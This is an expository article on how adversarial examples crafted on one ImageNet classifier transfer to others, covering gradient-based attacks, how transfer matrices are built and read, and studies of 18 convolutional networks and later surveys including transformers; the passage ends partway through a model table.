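# Pairwise transfer of adversarial examples across large collections of ImageNet classifiers

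## What a transfer matrix records and how to read it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including 50,000 validation images for testing. Modern neural networks label most of these correctly. Yet someone who has a network's parameters can make it mislabel a photograph, often with high confidence, by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change.

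A photograph altered to fool one network often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training images. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare images on their own model and use them against a system whose workings are secret. It also interests people who study how networks work, because if the same images fool two models, the models presumably respond to pixels in similar ways.

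A transfer matrix is a table of such results for a collection of models. Each row is a source model (often called a "surrogate"), the network whose gradients the attacker uses to make the adversarial examples. Each column is a target model that the attacker tries them on. Each cell gives the fooling rate, the share of the source's adversarial images that the target misclassifies. It helps to check the axes first, because some tables reverse this layout. The heatmap in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), for example, has sources in columns and targets in rows.

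### Untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and the budget

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two goals for attacking a model that gives an image *x* the label *f*(*x*). An untargeted attack succeeds if an image *x*\* close to *x* gets any label other than the correct one, *y*, so that *f*(*x*\*) ≠ *y*. A targeted attack succeeds if *x*\* gets a specific wrong label *y*\* that the attacker chose in advance, so that *f*(*x*\*) = *y*\*. Both definitions assume that the model labelled the original image correctly.

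Liu and colleagues found that when targeted adversarial examples are made on a single model, other models almost never assign them the attacker's chosen label. Most large matrices therefore record untargeted attacks. A matrix for targeted attacks instead records the matching rate, which is the share of adversarial images to which the target model assigns the attacker's label.

"Close" usually means that no pixel value moves by more than a perturbation budget ε:

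$$\max_k |x^{*}_k - x_k| \le \varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budgets on ImageNet are 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. In papers, ε = 16 means 16/255.

### From one gradient step to variance tuning

All the attacks below start from the loss *J*(*x*, *y*), which is large when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability for image *x*. An attack keeps the network's trained weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient ∇*J* with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

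The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. They treat the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near *x*. Under that approximation the best use of the budget is to move every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The effect is large because the small changes add up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the output shifts by ε*mn*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so even a tiny ε can produce a big shift. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel.

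The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance from *x*, and a single full-size step often misses. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report that FGSM produced error rates of only 63% to 69% on the very ImageNet model it attacked. The iterated form (I-FGSM) takes *T* small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x_0 = x,\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big)$$

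The clipping operation takes any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε and moves it to the nearest edge of the allowed range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same update, with the clipping called "projection". Some versions, including the one in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), start from a random point within the budget. Awad and colleagues start from the clean image, which makes their PGD identical to I-FGSM. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label *y*\* and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it.

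More steps fool the source more reliably, but the result may transfer worse. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of the source. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, take up the same analogy, with the source in the role of training data and the target in the role of unseen test data. Their remedy, VMI-FGSM, steadies the direction of the steps in two ways. Momentum carries over part of the earlier gradients, and a correction term *v* brings in gradients from nearby images. Both *g* and *v* start at zero, and each step runs as follows:

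1. Compute the gradient at the current image, $\hat g_{t+1} = \nabla_x J(x_t,y)$.
2. Add the correction from the previous step, rescale, and add the result to the accumulated direction:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\hat g_{t+1}+v_t}{\lVert \hat g_{t+1}+v_t\rVert_1}$$

3. Draw *N* random images $x^{i}$ whose pixel values differ from the current image by at most βε, and compute the next correction:

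$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x J(x^{i},y) - \nabla_x J(x_t,y)$$

4. Move the image by α sign(*g*<sub>*t*+1</sub>).

Wang and He call *v* the gradient variance, although it is the difference between an average and a single value rather than a statistical variance. The simpler attacks are special cases. Setting β to 0 removes the correction and leaves only momentum, which gives MI-FGSM. Setting the decay factor μ to 0 as well gives I-FGSM, and setting *T* to 1 gives FGSM.

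The usual settings have changed little. Wang and He used ε = 16/255, *T* = 10 steps of size ε/*T*, and μ = 1, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the same values. With Wang and He's *N* = 20, each step requires 21 gradients, so the attack computes 210 per image, compared with 10 for I-FGSM.

The extra work raises the success rate on other models. With Inception-v3 as the source, momentum alone fooled Inception-v4 on 43.6% of the images and variance tuning on 71.7%, while both attacks fooled the source every time. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports a similar gain with ResNet-34 as the source. The rate rose from 47.2% to 61.1% on VGG-16 and from 25.9% to 36.4% on the transformer Swin-T. Its seven targets ranked in the same order, from easiest to hardest to fool, under both attacks. This is only one comparison, but it suggests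 that the ranking of targets may stay the same when a change of attack alters the success rates. The rates also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that transferred rose by more than a fifth, while the number that fooled the source rose by less than 1%.

### The families that recur

The models in these tables fall into architecture families, whose members share a basic design and differ mainly in size. Most are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Transformers, which are newer, cut the image into patches and use self-attention, which lets each patch draw on information from other patches. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), whose matrix covers 306 pairs, describes the first five families below. The others appear among the 69 models or the base designs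 discussed in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022).

| Family | Basic design |
|---|---|
| VGG | Plain stack of convolutional layers with small 3×3 filters |
| Inception | Parallel branches with filters of several sizes |
| ResNet | Shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer |
| DenseNet | Direct connections between all the layers of a block |
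| MobileNet | Light network for phones, with each convolution split into two cheaper ones |
| EfficientNet | Convolutional design from an automated search |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, such as patches at the input |
| ViT | The original vision transformer, with one patch size throughout |
| Swin | Transformer that works in stages, from fine patches to coarse ones |
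| MLP-Mixer | Neither convolution nor attention; simple fully connected layers mix the patches |

### What goes in the denominator

A fooling rate of 50% means little until one knows which images it counts. Let *s* be the source, *t* the target and $x_i^{s}$ the adversarial version of image *i* made on *s*. For a set *D* of images, the cell is

$$F_{st}(D) = \frac{\text{number of } i \in D \text{ with } t(x_i^{s}) \ne y_i}{\text{number of } i \in D}$$

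and the conventions differ in their choice of *D*.

The simplest choice is to compute the fooling rate *F* over all the test images. The rate then includes images that the target mislabels even without an attack, so a target with a clean accuracy of 78% has a fooling rate of about 22% before any attack. Post-attack accuracy, the share of adversarial images that the target still labels correctly, equals 1 − *F*. Awad and colleagues report this accuracy in each cell of their matrix, so a low number means strong transfer.

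A second choice is to keep only the images that both models label correctly when clean. Hwang and colleagues do this for each pair, so the set of images changes from cell to cell. A stricter version keeps only images that every model in the study labels correctly. Liu and colleagues chose 100 such images for their five models in 2016 and reported accuracy in the cells, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500. The strict version gives every cell the same images but keeps only easy ones. In the collection of Su and colleagues, all 18 models gave the correct label for only 327 of 1,000 images. Their main matrix leaves out images misclassified before the attack but includes attacks that failed on the source.

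The third choice drops those failures and keeps only the images that the source labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This corresponds to an attacker who checks each image on the source before using it. Kurakin and colleagues reported one experiment both ways, which shows how much the choice affects the result. The source and target were Inception-v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, and ε was 16/255.

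| Attack | All images | Only attacks that succeeded on the source |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52% | 56% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely label | 32% | 13% |

The filter raises FGSM's transfer rate and cuts the iterated attack's by more than half. The iterated attack fooled the source nearly every time, so the filter removed almost no failed attacks. It mainly removed the images that the source misclassified before the attack, about 22% of the total. If the target also misclassified nearly all of those, the iterated attack's rate over all images should be about 22% plus 13% of the remaining 78%, or 32%. FGSM failed on the source much more often. Its failures were probably on images that are harder to attack, so removing them raises its rate. FGSM transfers four times as well as the iterated attack with the filter, but only 1.6 times as well without it.

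The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking of two targets. Suppose, hypothetically, that a source labels all 1,000 clean images correctly and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Post-attack accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Fooling rate, all images | 60% | 64% |
| Fooling rate, images labelled correctly when clean | 50% | 40% |

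Under attack, B misclassifies 640 images and A misclassifies 600, but B already misclassified 400 of its 640 before the attack. The attack made A misclassify 400 of the 800 images it had classified correctly (50%), and B only 240 of its 600 (40%). B is therefore the easier target when measured by total errors, but A is when measured by the share of correct answers lost to the attack.

The 64% matters to anyone who relies on B's output, but the all-images rate is a poor guide to whether accurate models are easier targets, because it includes errors on clean images. A target that the attack did not affect at all would still have a fooling rate equal to its clean error, so a less accurate target would look more vulnerable for that reason alone. The second count avoids this but compares A and B on different images. A's 800 may include difficult photographs that B never labelled correctly and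 that are easy to push into a wrong label. For comparing targets, the set on which all models agree seems the fairest of the three, provided the reader remembers how easy those images are. There is no settled standard, and *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that consistent and fair ways of comparing transfer still need research.

### Source, target and pair effects

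A high cell can have several causes. The source may produce examples that fool everything, the target may be easy to fool, or the two models may have something in common. A simple bookkeeping device separates these:

$$F_{st} = m + a_s + b_t + p_{st}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the off-diagonal cells. The source effect *a* is how much better than average a model's examples transfer across targets, and the target effect *b* is how much more easily than average other models' examples fool a model. The source effects sum to zero, as do the target effects. The pair effect *p* is the remainder. The decomposition excludes the diagonal, where each model is tested on its own examples and the cell measures white-box robustness.

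Wang and He's results for MI-FGSM provide a small example. The cells are percentages of 1,000 images, nearly all of which the tested models label correctly when clean. A least-squares fit to the twelve cells gives the effects in the last row and column.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | – | 43.6 | 42.4 | 35.7 | −5.5 |
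| Inception-v4 | 56.3 | – | 46.6 | 41.0 | −0.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 60.7 | 51.1 | – | 46.8 | +3.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 58.1 | 51.6 | 50.5 | – | +2.5 |
| Target effect | +7.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −6.7 | *m* = 48.7 |

For the attack from Inception-ResNet-v2 on Inception-v3, the additive model predicts a rate of 48.7 + 3.9 + 7.8 = 60.4%. The actual rate is 60.7%, which leaves a pair effect of 0.3 points. No pair effect in the table exceeds 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.6 points for a rate near 50% on 1,000 images. The close fit is only limited evidence for the additive model, because fitting seven free parameters to twelve cells leaves small remainders in any case. Still, the table shows no visible extra transfer among the three Inception models.

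Plain row averages would have slightly understated how well adversarial examples from Inception-v3 transfer. Inception-v3 is the easiest target, and its own row is the only one that leaves out that column. Its row average is 8.1 points below the mean, whereas its fitted source effect is −5.5.

In a heatmap of a larger matrix, with sources in rows, a strong source effect appears as a bright horizontal stripe and a strong target effect as a bright vertical one. Su and colleagues saw horizontal stripes from their two VGG networks. Pair effects can appear as blocks. If models of one family fool each other more than their source and target effects predict, they form a bright square along the diagonal, but only if the author has placed related models next to each other. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a clear example, in which iterated attacks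 between VGG networks of 13 and 16 layers succeeded more than 90% of the time, nearly twice the rate of attacks from any other architecture.

The same paper found that transfer is not symmetric, most obviously between different architectures. The additive model shows where the asymmetry comes from:

$$F_{st}-F_{ts} = (a_s-a_t) + (b_t-b_s) + (p_{st}-p_{ts})$$

Adversarial examples generated on Inception-v4 fool Inception-v3 on 56.3% of the images, while those generated on Inception-v3 fool Inception-v4 on 43.6%, a gap of 12.7 points. Inception-v4 being the better source accounts for 4.7 points and Inception-v3 being the easier target accounts for the other 8.0, so the whole gap is explained without any effect specific to the pair. Studies that average the two directions, as Hwang and colleagues do to measure similarity, lose this information by design.

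All the effects are relative to the collection. If half the models are ResNets and ResNets fool each other easily, every ResNet will look like a strong source, because its row average includes its high transfer rates to other ResNets. Rates also cannot exceed 100%, so under a very strong attack the cells cluster near that limit and pair effects shrink, even if the models are just as similar.

### What a full matrix costs

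Hwang and colleagues attacked 69 models using 5,000 images and 50 PGD steps per image. Each model's adversarial examples have to be generated only once, which takes 69 × 5,000 × 50 = 17.25 million gradient computations, each with a forward and a backward pass. Testing each model's examples on the other 68 models gives 69 × 68 = 4,692 ordered pairs and takes 4,692 × 5,000 = 23.46 million forward passes. Another 345,000 forward passes on the clean images show which ones each model classifies correctly.

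Reusing the adversarial examples keeps the total number of passes down. Hwang and colleagues state that testing a single pair of models in both directions takes (5,000 × 50 + 5,000) × 2 = 510,000 passes. Repeating that separately for all 2,346 pairs would take about 1.2 billion.

The computation needed to make examples grows in proportion to the number of models, while the computation needed to test them grows with the square of that number. A stronger attack increases only the computation for making examples. With the VMI-FGSM settings that Liu and colleagues used in 2023, 20 steps with 10 neighbours each, an image takes 220 gradients, and the total would rise from 17.25 million gradients to 75.9 million.

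Some researchers therefore fill in only part of the table. Awad and colleagues had 36 architectures, each trained in two ways, and judged that the full 72 × 72 matrix would take too much computation and be too hard to interpret. They ran 8 sources against 16 targets, or 128 of 5,184 cells. The sources were small versions of four architectures, so the experiment provides much more evidence about which targets are easy to fool than about which architectures make good sources.

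## The first large matrix: 18 convolutional networks and 306 pairs

Early experiments on transfer mostly used small datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In 2016 Liu and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet with five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16, and GoogLeNet, the first version of Inception. Their main untargeted attack started from the clean image and ran 100 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of its steps, to lower the probability of the correct label.

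The attack did not limit how much each pixel could change. Liu and colleagues reported a root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change in pixel value, of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. With smaller steps, which gave an RMSD below 2, the images still fooled the source network but transferred poorly.

The table below converts their accuracies on the 100 test images into fooling rates and adds source and target effects from a least-squares fit.

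| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 | +4.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | – | 79 | 79 | 88 | +1.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | – | 79 | 82 | −0.7 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | – | 95 | +5.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | – | −10.6 |
| Target effect | −4.4 | −1.2 | −2.3 | +1.7 | +6.2 | *m* = 79.7 |

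VGG-16 is the best source, though only 1.5 points ahead of ResNet-152. GoogLeNet is by far the worst source and also the easiest target.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the ResNets did not reliably fool each other more often than other networks fooled them. Examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of the images, while those from the two deeper ResNets fooled it on 82% and 79%. This comparison favors VGG-16, because its examples transfer well to most targets. After source and target effects are removed, the six cells between ResNets are on average 2.3 points higher than expected. With 100 images, a single cell near 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so this is at most weak evidence of a family effect. The largest pair effect, 10.2 points, is from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, which belong to different families.

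A one-step attack along the gradient at about the same RMSD transferred slightly better on average (82% against 80%), even though it did not always fool the source network.

Targeted attacks from a single source had matching rates of 4% or less on other networks. Liu and colleagues then averaged the output probabilities of four networks, attacked this ensemble, and tested the results on the fifth. The matching rate on the fifth network rose to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50). Untargeted ensemble attacks reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less, with a smaller RMSD of about 17.

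They also sent targeted adversarial examples to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know, and judged the returned labels themselves. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the picture for 57% of the examples made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on an ensemble. It returned labels close to the target label for 2% and 18%, respectively.

### Eighteen models and four attacks

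Su and colleagues presented a much larger matrix at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2018. Their 18 networks give 306 ordered pairs, compared with 20 for five networks. The collection includes the VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet families, plus two families with one model each, AlexNet and NASNet. AlexNet, from 2012, has only five convolutional layers and started the wave of deep networks on ImageNet. NASNet, from 2017, uses building blocks that an automated search assembled on a smaller dataset. The matrix has no transformers because all the models date from 2017 or earlier.

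The table lists the models with the input widths from the released code, *Adversarial Survey* (2018).

| Family | Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Input width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 60 | 56.9% | 227 |
| VGG | VGG-16 | 138 | 71.5% | 224 |
| | VGG-19 | 144 | 71.1% | 224 |
| Inception | Inception-v1 | 6.7 | 69.8% | 224 |
| | Inception-v2 | 11.3 | 73.9% | 224 |
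| | Inception-v3 | 23.9 | 78.0% | 299 |
| | Inception-v4 | 42.9 | 80.2% | 299 |
| | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56.1 | 80.4% | 299 |
| ResNet | ResNet-v2-50 | 25.7 | 75.6% | 299 |
| | ResNet-v2-101 | 44.8 | 77.0% | 299 |
| | ResNet-v2-152 | 60.6 | 77.8% | 299 |
| DenseNet | DenseNet-121 | 8.2 | 74.9% | 224 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 14.4 | 76.1% | 224 |
| | DenseNet-161 | 29.0 | 77.6% | 224 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet-0.25 | 0.5 | 41.5% | 224 |
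| | MobileNet-0.50 | 1.4 | 59.1% | 224 |
| | MobileNet-1.0 | 4.3 | 70.9% | 224 |
| NASNet | NASNet | 88.9 | 82.7% | 331 |

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random validation images and attacked each model in four ways. FGSM and I-FGSM work as described earlier, with a fixed budget ε. The other two, C&W (after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner) and EAD-L1, have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that succeeds. For a chosen wrong label *y*\*, C&W solves

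$$\min_{x^*}\;\lambda f(x^*) + \lVert x^*-x\rVert_2^2,\qquad f(x^*)=\max\Big\{\max_{i\ne y^*} Z_i(x^*) - Z_{y^*}(x^*),\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

*Z<sub>i</sub>* is the network's raw score for label *i*, before the scores are converted to probabilities. While some other label outscores *y*\*, *f* is positive and the optimiser tries to close the gap. Once *y*\* leads by the margin κ, *f* stays at −κ and only the distance term can still improve, so the optimiser shrinks the change. A binary search over λ then finds the best balance between the two terms. In the untargeted version, some wrong label must lead the correct one by κ.

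EAD-L1 adds a second distance penalty, β‖*x*\* − *x*‖<sub>1</sub>, which is β times the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty favours leaving many pixels unchanged and concentrating the change on the rest. With β = 0, the attack is the same as C&W.

A larger κ pushes the image further past the source's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. This helps transfer but makes the attack fail more often on the source. The same κ is also harder to reach on some networks than on others, because networks produce scores on different scales. At κ = 40 the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50, which is among the most vulnerable of the 18 by other measures. Part of the difference between rows in the C&W and EAD-L1 heatmaps may therefore come from the score scales.

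### Cropping, padding and what a cell counts

An adversarial image made for a network with 299-pixel inputs does not fit one that takes 224. Su and colleagues found that ordinary resizing can greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped the image to its centre when the source network had the larger input and added a border when it had the smaller one. Their paper describes the border as white, but the code in *Adversarial Survey* fills it with zeros, which is mid-grey on its pixel scale.

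Cropping an image from 299 to 224 pixels wide keeps 56% of its area, and padding one from 224 to 299 produces an image that is 44% border. Given the input widths above, 186 of the 306 pairs need one or the other. These include 174 of the 266 pairs from different families but only 12 of the 40 pairs within a family. All 12 are in the Inception family, and pairs within the ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet families need no adjustment.

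The script crops or pads the clean image in the same way and skips it if the target then mislabels it. An error caused by the border alone therefore does not count as a successful attack, though the border could still make the target less certain and easier to fool. The check also makes the number of images vary from cell to cell. Based on clean accuracy, the MobileNet-0.25 column uses at most about 415 images, while the cells between NASNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 could use up to about 800.

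The count includes attacks that failed on the source, which matters mainly for FGSM. If a source resists FGSM, these failures can lower its whole row in the heatmap. A weak row may therefore mean that the source was hard to attack, rather than that its successful examples transferred badly.

### VGG stripes and family blocks

VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources under all four attacks, targeted and untargeted. Su and colleagues suggest this is because a VGG network is a plain stack of convolutions, from which the other designs developed. Their experiment does not test that explanation, but we can check some others using the same collection of networks.

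Input size alone cannot account for the stripes. The DenseNets, the MobileNets and two of the Inceptions take 224-pixel inputs, as VGG does, so they also never lose part of a perturbation to cropping, yet they have no comparable stripe. Parameter count is an unlikely cause, because NASNet, which has the most parameters after the VGGs, does not do well as a source. High clean accuracy is not the reason either, since both VGGs are in the less accurate half of the 18. VGG is also not the best source in general. ConvNeXt is the best in later surveys that include transformers, and VGG's advantage did not appear in later tests on commercial services.

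The second pattern is a set of blocks along the diagonal, where transfer is high between networks of the same family. Under untargeted I-FGSM, transfer between different depths within the ResNet, DenseNet or VGG family was close to 100%, while transfer to other families could be much weaker. Su and colleagues propose that recent architectures have distinctive features that keep adversarial examples from transferring outside the family.

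Some of that contrast may come from the cropping and padding. A ResNet's examples are passed to other ResNets unchanged, but lose nearly half their pixels when cropped for a VGG or a DenseNet. The fairest comparisons are between families with the same input size, such as DenseNet and VGG, or ResNet and the three later Inceptions. Inception has the most members but is not among the families with near-perfect internal transfer. Possible reasons include that its versions differ in more than depth and that 12 of its 20 internal pairs involve a change of image size.

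The blocks also contrast with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose ResNets fooled each other on 77% to 87% of images and fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet about as often. Those results, from five networks, show that a shared basic design does not guarantee a large family bonus. The two studies used different attacks, sizes of change and versions of ResNet, and neither varied these separately, so any of them could explain the difference.

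Transfer was also asymmetric for some pairs. VGG-16's examples transferred very well to Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's examples did not transfer well to VGG-16. Both models take 224-pixel images, so cropping does not explain the asymmetry. VGG-16's strong source effect may be enough to explain it.

### A budget of 76/255

The main I-FGSM heatmap uses ε = 0.3. The code scales pixel values to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, so this is equivalent to 76.5/255, almost five times the 16/255 used in later transfer studies and almost ten times 8/255. A perturbation of this size could move a mid-grey pixel most of the way to black or white.

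With a perturbation budget this large, it is unclear how far the heatmaps describe attacks that a person would fail to notice. Liu and colleagues lengthened a single FGSM step computed on VGG-16 until each image fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and every image did so by an RMSD of about 87. FGSM at ε = 0.3 gives an RMSD of up to 76.5, not far below that. At this budget, a network that first fails at 10/255 and one that first fails at 70/255 both count as fooled.

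Plain noise of this strength might also cause many errors. Liu and colleagues tried Gaussian noise and found that it transferred far worse than their gradient attacks. Su and colleagues' heatmaps include no noise baseline at 76.5, so readers cannot use them to separate the effect of the gradient's direction from the effect of heavy damage to the image.

The supplement has I-FGSM heatmaps at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, or 25.5/255 and 51/255. Transfer falls as the budget shrinks, but even at ε = 0.1, a third of the largest budget, the VGG networks are still strong sources and networks of the same design still fool each other more easily. All three budgets are above 16/255, the budget that later became standard, so these heatmaps cannot show how strong either pattern would be at that budget.

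The large ε also complicates the ranking of the attacks. For untargeted transfer, Su and colleagues rank FGSM first, then I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and C&W. The large ε lets FGSM and I-FGSM make large changes, while EAD-L1 and C&W look for the smallest change that works, so the ranking partly reflects how much each attack alters the image.

A similar problem affects the finding that I-FGSM transfers better with fewer iterations. The code sets each step to ε/*T*, so a pixel moves the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all *T* steps. If the signs were random, the typical change would be ε/√*T*, or about 24/255 after 10 steps and 11/255 after 50. Real gradients are not random, but some signs do flip, so extra steps may leave a smaller change in the image. This smaller perturbation could explain the weaker transfer, as could overfitting to the source.

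### Identifying a hidden model's family

Su and colleagues propose using the family blocks to find out what kind of network a secret system runs. The investigator makes adversarial examples on one model from each candidate family, submits them to the system and records how often each set fools it. If examples from a DenseNet succeed almost every time and those from other families do much worse, the hidden network is probably a DenseNet. The method needs only the labels the system returns.

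Simply picking the family with the highest fooling rate would be a mistake, because VGG examples do well against almost everything. A better rule subtracts each source's average strength first. In the notation of the additive model, the investigator compares

$$F_{st}-a_s = m + b_t + p_{st}$$

across the sources *s*. The hidden model *t* is the same in every comparison, so *m* and *b<sub>t</sub>* are constant, and only the pair effect can change the order. The investigator can estimate the source effects in advance on models that they own.

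The table of Liu and colleagues shows how the method fares when the blocks are weak. Suppose that the hidden network is ResNet-50. The highest raw fooling rate is VGG-16's 83%, which points to the wrong family. After the subtraction, ResNet-152 comes first with 78.0, but VGG-16 has 77.5, ResNet-101 has 77.2 and GoogLeNet has 76.6. With 100 images those differences mean nothing. (The source effects here come from a fit that includes ResNet-50, so a real investigator would have slightly worse information.)

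The gaps between families are much larger in the matrix of Su and colleagues, so the same procedure should work better there. They suggested the procedure but did not report testing it on a hidden model. It would also need to allow a "none of these" result, because even if the hidden model has an unfamiliar design, adversarial examples from one of the candidates will still fool it most often.

### Distortion and accuracy

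The study's best-known result comes from a different experiment, in which Su and colleagues measured how large a change it takes to make a network give a randomly chosen wrong label when the attacker has that network's own gradients. For I-FGSM, they searched for the smallest sufficient ε on each image, lowering ε after a success and raising it after a failure. The average change to the most altered pixel is the network's ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distortion, and a higher value means greater white-box robustness.

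Plotted against clean accuracy, the results roughly follow a line for some of the models:

$$\ell_\infty\ \text{distortion} = \big[\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

The classification error is 1 − accuracy. Halving it lowers the distortion by 0.029 × ln 2 = 0.02, or about 5/255, whatever the starting error. The formula gives the following values for the six models used in the fit.

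| Model | Clean accuracy | Distortion from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 9.6/255 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1% | 6.6/255 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 6.5/255 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 4.7/255 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 3.8/255 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 2.8/255 |

The same form fitted the distortion under C&W and a robustness score called CLEVER, which estimates, without running a particular attack, the smallest change that could fool a network. The trend also held on the 327 images that all 18 networks label correctly, so it does not depend on more accurate networks being tested on harder images.

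Su and colleagues suggest that accurate networks may distinguish more finely between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, so that a small change to an image can make them confuse one with another. This can explain only part of the trade-off, because it persisted when they repeated the attack with the label each network ranked least likely, which is rarely similar to the correct one.

The choice of six models matters more. They form the Pareto frontier, which means that no other model in the collection beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. This selection guarantees that robustness falls as accuracy rises, because a model that was better on both would have excluded the other from the frontier. The frontier still shows that no network was best on both, since such a network would have been the only point. But the formula describes the best combinations available in 2018 rather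 than what usually happens when accuracy improves.

The formula does not reliably predict distortion for the other twelve models. MobileNet-0.50 has 59.1% accuracy, for which the formula gives a distortion of 9.2/255, nearly as high as AlexNet's, yet it was among the most vulnerable networks. Within families, distortion can even rise with accuracy. From ResNet-v2-50 to ResNet-v2-152, accuracy rises from 75.6% to 77.8%, and the formula implies that distortion falls from 5.4/255 to 4.7/255. But Su and colleagues found that distortion rose slightly with depth among the ResNets, DenseNets and Inceptions.

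Parameter count does not predict robustness any better. AlexNet and ResNet-v2-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks. This supports Su and colleagues' conclusion that architecture matters more than size. The line reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, which ImageNet classifiers have since passed, so it cannot hold for much more accurate models.

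The law describes white-box attacks, so it does not imply that accurate models are easier to fool with transferred examples, as readers sometimes assume. The two experiments also differ in scale, since the 76.5/255 used for the main transfer heatmap is 8 to 27 times the distortion that the formula gives for the six frontier models.

White-box and transferred perturbations also differ in direction. White-box distortion measures how far a network is from an error along its own gradients, whereas a transferred example follows another network's gradients. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five networks and found them almost perpendicular. A network can therefore misclassify an image after a tiny change computed from its own gradients, yet classify it correctly after a much larger change computed from another network's. Su and colleagues did not analyse how the columns of the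 matrix vary with clean accuracy, which would show whether accurate networks are easier transfer targets.

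## Wider surveys with transformers: released weights and a shared training recipe

The 18 networks of Su and colleagues are all convolutional, but two larger surveys include transformers. For ARES-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, Chang Liu and colleagues mostly used weights that other developers had released, so their models differ in training as well as design. (Yanpei Liu led the five-network study of 2016.) Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures themselves with a shared recipe.

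### ARES-Bench: 55 models in two heatmaps

ARES-Bench covers 55 models from eight families. Nineteen were adversarially trained, 12 of them by Liu and colleagues. The table covers the other 36. Of these, 24 were trained only on the standard labelled ImageNet images, nine were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 categories, and three were pretrained on unlabelled images.

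| Family | Type | Models | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Convolutional | 3 | 69.6–72.2% | – |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 5 | 75.9–81.5% | – |
| DenseNet | Convolutional | 3 | 74.7–77.4% | – |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 6 | 83.2–84.3% | 84.6–86.6% |
| ViT | Transformer | 8 | 74.4–75.8% | 81.4–85.8% |
| XCiT | Transformer | 3 | 82.4–83.0% | – |
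| T2T | Transformer | 3 | 81.6–82.4% | – |
| Swin | Transformer | 5 | 83.2–83.4% | 83.3–86.3% |

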